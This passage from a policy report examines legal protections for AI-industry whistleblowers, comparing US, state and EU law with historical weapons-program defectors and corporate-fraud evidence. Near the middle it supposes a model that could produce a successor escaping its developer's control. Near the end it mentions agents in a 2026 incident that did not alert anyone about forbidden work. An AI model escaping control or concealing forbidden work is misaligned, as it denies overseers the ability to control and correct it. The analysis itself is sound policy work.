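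Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the police, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, and companies could not force them into private arbitration.

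Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill's wording on dangers has a serious weakness. The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could cite almost any response in its defense. An employee deciding whether to speak often cannot know what managers are doing about a problem, and the phrase has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. Supporters of the wording could still say that it gives companies a reason to fix problems quickly.

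The bill also does not cover breaches of state law, though states have passed most of the American rules on AI safety. It would not protect an engineer who reported a breach of SB 53.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of getting the protections to a vote. The Great American AI Act, a wide-ranging bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. S.1792 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

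Members of Congress have also put forward the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, which would create a federal regulator for the most capable models. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that none had become law and that none would override stronger state laws. The protections in California and Illinois would therefore probably remain in force if any of the proposals passed.

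### Silencing agreements, outside testers and shares

Critics of the federal bills say they leave companies three ways to keep people quiet. The most familiar is a confidentiality agreement. The bills would stop a company from enforcing one against someone who had made a protected report, but this does little for a person still deciding whether to speak. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The report found that sweeping agreements discourage employees from coming forward even when the agreements are void, because employees do not know they are void.

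Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already bars companies from imposing agreements that would stop someone from reporting to the SEC. The SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anyone. It brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Companies still write such agreements despite the rule.

SB 53 forbids developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but an agreement can discourage a report without forbidding it. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to ban agreements that forbid or discourage reports.

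S.1792 might not protect outside testers, because they are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. Developers let independent groups examine their models, often without paying them, and a tester might discover that a company had published only the favorable results. If the tester reported this, the developer could retaliate by cutting off the group's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone whose written agreement gives them access to a non-public AI system.

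An earlier whistleblower law also left some workers unprotected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under it, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that it also covered contractors' employees.

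The third difficulty is that much of an AI researcher's wealth may be in shares they can sell only if the company gives them the chance. In 2024, Kokotajlo risked shares worth nearly $2 million. It is unclear whether the federal bills would treat taking back shares as retaliation, or how a court would value shares in a private company.

Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year, holds $2 million in shares, and gets her job back after a year. Double back pay would bring her $800,000. If the company kept the shares and the court gave her nothing for them, she would be $1.2 million worse off, before subtracting the salary she missed. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence naming the loss of equity as retaliation would solve this.

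### The case against broader protection

Business groups had mixed success against SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Several arguments support keeping whistleblower protection narrow.

A whistleblower's report about a dangerous model could itself be dangerous, because it might describe a way around the model's safeguards or a weakness in the company's security. It would often contain trade secrets too. California and Illinois tell officials to consider such risks before they pass reports on. These risks are a strong argument against protecting people who publish whatever they like, but a much weaker one against letting more people report confidentially to a government office. They also do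 not explain why a contractor should have less protection than an employee who knows the same secret.

Opponents can also argue that a low threshold would bring in many mistaken reports, since experts disagree about which models are dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that reports of danger should be better informed if only safety staff can make them. But officials can set aside a poor report, which is better than never hearing about a danger they could have acted on.

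Gitau and colleagues suggest that courts should presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. Some employees might abuse this protection. They could, for example, make a report to delay being fired for poor work. The company could rebut the presumption, but it might have to go to court to do so.

Companies might also respond by telling fewer people. If a new law doubled each person's chance of reporting a secret but the company halved the number of people who knew it, the expected number of reports would stay the same. A company can do this only up to a point, because people who don't know about a model can't work on it.

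### An engineer with a secret

Suppose a research engineer at a large developer in San Francisco learns that an unreleased model has tripled the speed of the company's research. Executives have told the few people who know to keep it secret. She thinks the government should know. If she reports it, her legal protection would depend mostly on whether the company broke a rule by hiding the speedup.

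She probably cannot use SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger, because she is not on the safety team. She might qualify if part of her job were to test models for dangerous abilities, but she would then have to connect faster research with one of the catastrophes in the act. She could argue that a model this good at improving its successors may soon produce one that escapes the company's control, and that more than 50 people could die. A court might find her argument reasonable but not "specific".

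California's general law protects every employee, so it offers her a better chance, but she needs a violation to report. SB 53 does not require developers to announce how much a model speeds up their research, and keeping quiet is not the same as making a false statement. She would have reasonable cause to report a violation if she had good evidence of any of these:

- The company's safety framework promised to assess or restrict a model like this one, and the company did not do so.
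- The company assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally but left the assessment out of its summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.
- The company told the public that its internal models posed no such risk when it had evidence that they did.

The law could protect an insider even if she turned out to be wrong. But if the company had promised nothing about research speed in its framework, made no assessment and said nothing in public, she might find no violation.

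If she worked in New York, she would not need to be on the safety team or to foresee more than 50 victims. She would still have to describe a substantial and specific danger, and a report that "research is going faster" might not be enough by itself. Illinois law has a similar test but requires only a good-faith belief. From January 2027 she could also report breaches of either state's AI act, but she could not report a failure to follow a safety framework under the Illinois act until 2028.

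An insider whose contract was under EU law would first have to ask whether the AI Act applied to the model she was concerned about. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, excludes models that companies use for research before putting them on the market. If the company never planned to release the model, she might have no breach to report. If it planned to release the model in Europe, the act's safety rules would already apply to the company, according to METR.

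S.1792 would cover her in any state and would let her argue that the secret endangered national security. She might also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and its order to keep quiet would help her do that.

None of these laws would clearly protect her if she called a journalist first, except the EU directive in an emergency. Illinois's new clause might protect her if she worked in Illinois and the company had broken the state's AI act. METR suggests consulting a lawyer before reporting anything, even through a company's internal channel, and lists groups that can help people find one or pay the fees.

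## Which protections for AI insiders does the weapons record support?

The weapons record supports letting any employee report a serious danger in confidence, even if it breaks no law, to a body with the expertise to understand the report and the power to check it. The cases also suggest that people need a safe way to leave. No whistleblower law protected Pasechnik, Alibek, Vanunu, Kamel or Mirzayanov, so their cases do not show whether such laws lead people to speak. The evidence on that question comes mainly from corporate fraud, where rewards seem to have worked better than a ban on retaliation.

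The argument from secret weapons to AI laws runs as follows:

- Insiders supplied important facts that other sources lacked.
- AI developers can hide facts of similar importance.
- Legal protection makes insiders likelier to disclose such facts, or to disclose them sooner.
- Governments should therefore strengthen the protection of AI insiders.

### From weapons to AI

Pasechnik explained what the Soviet research was for, and Vanunu described a plant that American scientists had failed to find in eight visits. The Iraqi government told inspectors more than Kamel did, but it confessed partly because it expected him to talk. A whistleblower law could have a similar effect on an AI developer. Managers who think an employee might report a failed safety test have a reason to disclose it first, even if nobody reports it.

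AI developers can hide important work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

Whether the facts hidden at AI developers matter as much as those hidden in weapons programs is less clear. The Soviet program made weapons meant to kill large numbers of people, while the incidents that outsiders uncovered in 2026 were computer break-ins and a hijacked website. The answer depends on what future models will be able to do, which experts dispute. But a confidential reporting office costs little, so it could be worth having even if the chance of a disaster is small.

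The weapons cases give the least support to the claim that legal protection makes people speak. Pasechnik, Alibek, Vanunu and Kamel all spoke after leaving their own countries, and Mirzayanov published at home only once Russia had a freer press. Feeling safe probably mattered to them, but these five cases cannot show what would have persuaded the thousands who stayed silent.

### What protection and rewards changed in corporate fraud

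Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the fraud. Excluding cases that a company's own managers or directors revealed, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group, and the SEC exposed 7 percent.

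Financial rewards seem to have led more employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. The law matters most in industries that bill the government heavily, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent elsewhere, and the gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and layers of management. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards do not seem to have attracted many false claims. However, the percentages imply only about 20 healthcare cases, which is a small sample to base policy on.

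Protection from dismissal had no visible effect. Besides protecting employees who report fraud, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made public companies set up confidential channels. The employees' share of exposed frauds then fell from 18 to 13 percent. But a share can fall simply because someone else is catching more, and the auditors' share rose over the same period from 6 to 24 percent. If every other group had kept the same proportions to one another, the employees' share would have become:

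18% × (100 − 24) / (100 − 6) ≈ 14.6%

The auditors' improvement therefore explains most of the fall. The protection was also weak in practice, because the Labor Department dismissed most of the early complaints. The study offers no evidence that the act helped employees to speak, but it did not test the effect of strong protection.

Of the employees who spoke out and whose names became public, 82 percent said their employer had then fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

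Newer studies look at whether rewards prevent wrongdoing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Because the act applied to nearly all public companies at once, Berger and Lee used the False Claims Acts that some states had passed earlier to create a comparison group. They found that the whistleblower provision cut the likelihood of financial fraud by 12 to 22 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* Dodd-Frank combined rewards with anonymity and a ban on retaliation, so we can't tell from this result which of them reduced fraud.

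Raleigh found in a 2024 study that the same program could deter insider trading, according to Monash University's *How whistleblowing incentives stop insider trading*. Insider trading leaves little paper trail, so it resembles secret AI research somewhat more closely than accounting fraud does. Another economist, Leder-Luis, used Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016 to study four groups of whistleblower lawsuits. He estimated that the government saved about ten times the settlement amounts, according to whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, though that website has an interest in encouraging such lawsuits.

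Copying the SEC's rewards would do little for AI staff at present. The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so even a 30 percent share would come to $300,000. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, cites self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, including shares. The reward would replace less than seven months of that pay. If a danger broke no law, there would be no fine to share. A fixed payment for a confirmed report, like the million dollars Szilard proposed in 1961, would not depend on a fine.

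Rewards also depend on the agency that pays them. Between April and July 2025, the SEC turned down whistleblowers in 31 consecutive orders. By mid-July it had paid about $20 million that year, compared with $255 million in all of 2024, according to Mondaq's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Slow Amid Record Denials and Heightened Scrutiny* (2025).

Money is rarely a whistleblower's only motive. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample of 30 people from lists of well-known whistleblowers. They found that at least 87 percent had some moral motive and 27 percent had a financial one, but only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. The sample is therefore weak evidence about colleagues who kept quiet, the people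 a reward would have to persuade.

Even a very effective law would leave some secrets intact for years. Suppose each person who knew a secret had a 1 in 200 chance of speaking each year, and a law tripled that chance. A secret known to 20 people would still last more than three years on average. Tripling is roughly the gap between healthcare and other industries in the share of exposed frauds that insiders revealed, although that share doesn't measure how likely each insider is to speak.

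### Lawful dangers and junior staff

Vanunu was a technician and exposed no breach of a treaty, so his case is the best argument for protections that cover junior staff and dangers that break no law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the Institute for Law & AI, gives a similar example for AI, in which a company releases a model even though its testers found that it can give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, a tester who tells the government may have no protection.

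Trade secret law leaves another gap. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who reported a danger that broke no law might win a case over her firing and still be sued for revealing the secret. Ganz and Koch would close this gap by extending immunity to every protected disclosure.

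They would also protect contractors, outside evaluators and people who raise concerns as part of their normal work. Otherwise, an employer can argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was just doing his job, and so was not a whistleblower. Three months after their guide appeared in July 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who said that talking to METR had been his job.

The weapons cases also show the limits of what junior staff can report. Many Soviet researchers did not know what their work was for, and Vanunu probably could not tell that some of the plutonium he saw came from old weapons. An AI engineer might likewise notice that a test result had disappeared but not know that her managers had repeated the test for a good reason. Such gaps in knowledge are a reason to have a competent office assess her report, but they do not justify letting her employer punish her for making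 it.

### An office that can check

Pasechnik spoke to people who already understood germ weapons and whose governments could raise the matter with Gorbachev. But when Israelis tipped off the American embassy about Dimona in 1967, American officials could check the information only by asking Israel for another visit.

An office that receives AI reports would need a legal right to demand training logs and enough staff who can read them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year. Beri and Baker cite critics who estimate that 30 to 50 people sort these tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. Poor handling also discourages future reports. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

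Deadlines might help with this. Ganz and Koch cite EU rules that require authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Three months could be too long if a developer is about to start using the model in question, so an AI office would also need a fast procedure for urgent cases.

The office should look for documents as well as testimony. In Iraq, the papers from Kamel's farm corrected his account of VX, and an AI developer's logs and test results could likewise correct an engineer's memory. But an employee who copies files can easily be accused of theft. A safer arrangement would let her tell the office which records exist and where they are, and let the office order the company to preserve and hand them over. The company might still alter them, as Iraq did when it "recreated" purchase records, but it would risk being exposed by other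 employees or backup copies.

Curveball stopped providing information once he could stay in Germany, which is a reason to check informants' stories before rewarding them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest paying rewards only when independent evidence confirms a report. Protection from dismissal should not depend on this confirmation, because an honest employee often cannot know in advance whether she is right. Ganz and Koch would protect anyone whose belief was reasonable for a person with similar expertise.

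Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If an office regularly fined companies over false reports, companies would have less reason to obey the rules, because obeying them would no longer protect against fines.

Anonymous reports are harder to screen because the office cannot easily check whether the person had access to the facts. Beri and Baker would allow people to report through a lawyer or an anonymous online system. Investigators could ask follow-up questions through either one without learning the person's name, and a lawyer could also confirm where the person worked. The office should record whether two reports might come from the same source.

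### A safe way out

Pasechnik and Alibek could speak freely because they had somewhere safe to live. Most AI staff do not need asylum, but many in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer. Someone who loses her job may have to leave the country before a court can hear her case. Ganz and Koch propose letting her stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe her report is true. That condition matters because the right to stay can tempt people to invent a story, as it probably tempted Curveball.

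For people abroad, Beri and Baker suggest the S visa, which the United States could grant to someone who reports AI chip smuggling, for example.

A safe exit also depends on income. In data that Ganz and Koch cite, shares make up 44 to 57 percent of Anthropic engineers' pay, or about $245,000 to $317,000 a year at the median. Ganz and Koch too want laws to cover lost shares explicitly. Getting the old job back may not help much if colleagues resent the report and other companies in a small industry hear about it. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half the people in Beri and Baker's sample.

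Protection can fail if it keeps someone alive but gives him no future. Kamel had few prospects in Jordan, and he went home and was killed. An AI insider without a salary would be more likely to accept a settlement that required silence. Pay while a case is pending, or a fund for legal and living costs, would make such a settlement easier to refuse.

### The security objection

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, was also an insider who disclosed secret weapons work. He joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team and passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Decrypted cables revealed him as a spy in 1949, according to the Nuclear Museum. He confessed the following January and served nine years in prison.

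Fuchs probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. Georgy Flyorov, the Soviet physicist who noticed the missing American papers in 1942, put the gain at one or two years at most. He explained that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make their own reactors and plutonium, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).

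The same kind of betrayal could do more damage in AI. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but it still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who gave a rival a model's weights would be handing over the finished product, which the rival could start running almost immediately if it had enough chips.

News of Fuchs's betrayal also affected American decisions. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. It is unclear how much the Fuchs case influenced that order, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) finds that it definitely influenced Truman's next one. A leak to a rival could likewise persuade a government to speed up its own AI program, the opposite of what most worried AI staff want.

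No whistleblower law would have protected Fuchs, who secretly gave weapon designs to a foreign power. But his justification sounds much like a whistleblower's. According to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*, he thought the science was too important for one faction to own. A law that protected people for their sincere motives would therefore be dangerous, and it is safer to base protection on what they disclosed and to whom.

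LawAI raises a commercial version of the objection. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one employee who had access to them.

### Confidential reports and public ones

Reporting in confidence to officials with security clearance avoids most of these risks. But those officials then control what happens next, and they may have their own reasons to keep quiet, as the UN inspectors did when they withheld Kamel's statement that Iraq's weapons were gone. Vanunu's public disclosure was harder to suppress, but it had little effect on policy.

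Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in American law because, they say, the United States has no precedent for it. They acknowledge that international best practice protects it when a danger is urgent or grave, or when nobody deals with persistent wrongdoing. Their advice may be realistic about what legislators will pass, but it leaves an insider with no protected alternative if the confidential office does nothing.

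A narrower rule could answer much of the security objection by protecting people who go public only after the office has missed its deadline, and who reveal no weights, code or instructions for causing harm. An engineer could then tell a newspaper that a model had helped with making biological weapons in a safety test, but not how she had got it to help. The rule would still carry some risk, because news that something is possible can encourage rivals to attempt it.

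### If AI work becomes classified

The government could classify some AI research, especially if it began to treat the most capable models as weapons. An engineer might then commit a crime by describing her work to a state attorney general who lacked clearance. The reporting channels in California and Illinois would be of little use to her, and she could go to prison for talking to a newspaper.

Federal law would not automatically fill the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers many federal employees but not the staff of intelligence agencies, who come under separate laws. A classified AI project might also employ both company engineers and government staff, so two colleagues who saw the same failed test could have different rights.

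Congress could prepare for this by choosing an office with security-cleared AI experts that every member of such a project could contact. The office would have to be independent of the agency running the project. Soviet scientists could report only to the government that had ordered the work. An American engineer who could go to an independent inspector or a congressional committee would be better off, but only if they were allowed to know that her project existed.

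### Insiders as a check on AI agreements

Some researchers want to use insiders to verify international limits on AI. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. The other three rely on security features in AI chips or on devices attached to the chips, and much of that technology does not exist yet.

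Their whistleblower program is meant to solve the problem that Rotblat's proposal faced in Iraq, where speaking to a foreigner could be fatal. A country would periodically send its relevant AI staff to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so anyone watching couldn't tell who had reported something. Inside, an employee could read what her employer had declared about her work and tell the inspectors whether it was true. She could describe a violation but not hand over models, data or code, which would make it much harder for a spy like Fuchs to use the system.

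*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and interviews held in neutral places with guarantees of safety. It rates both programs as feasible within a year. They would be quick to set up because they need no new hardware, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work. A government could give the forbidden work to a few loyal people and keep it from everyone else, much as the Soviet Union did.

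Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. He would extend asylum to their families. He also proposes interviewing staff, an idea he takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to do so. The convention also lets a member state demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No country has ever used this power.

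Scher also suggests research into lie detectors, but admits that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. The Iraqi major who falsely supported Curveball's story passed a polygraph. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

Automation could undermine all of these proposals by leaving fewer people to interview. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, but future models may need far fewer. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses. The agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI did not alert anyone, so developers cannot yet count on AI systems to report forbidden work.

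Even a true report might not lead to an inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, gives a council the power to approve challenge inspections. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would need consensus to act, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories, however good the insider's evidence was.
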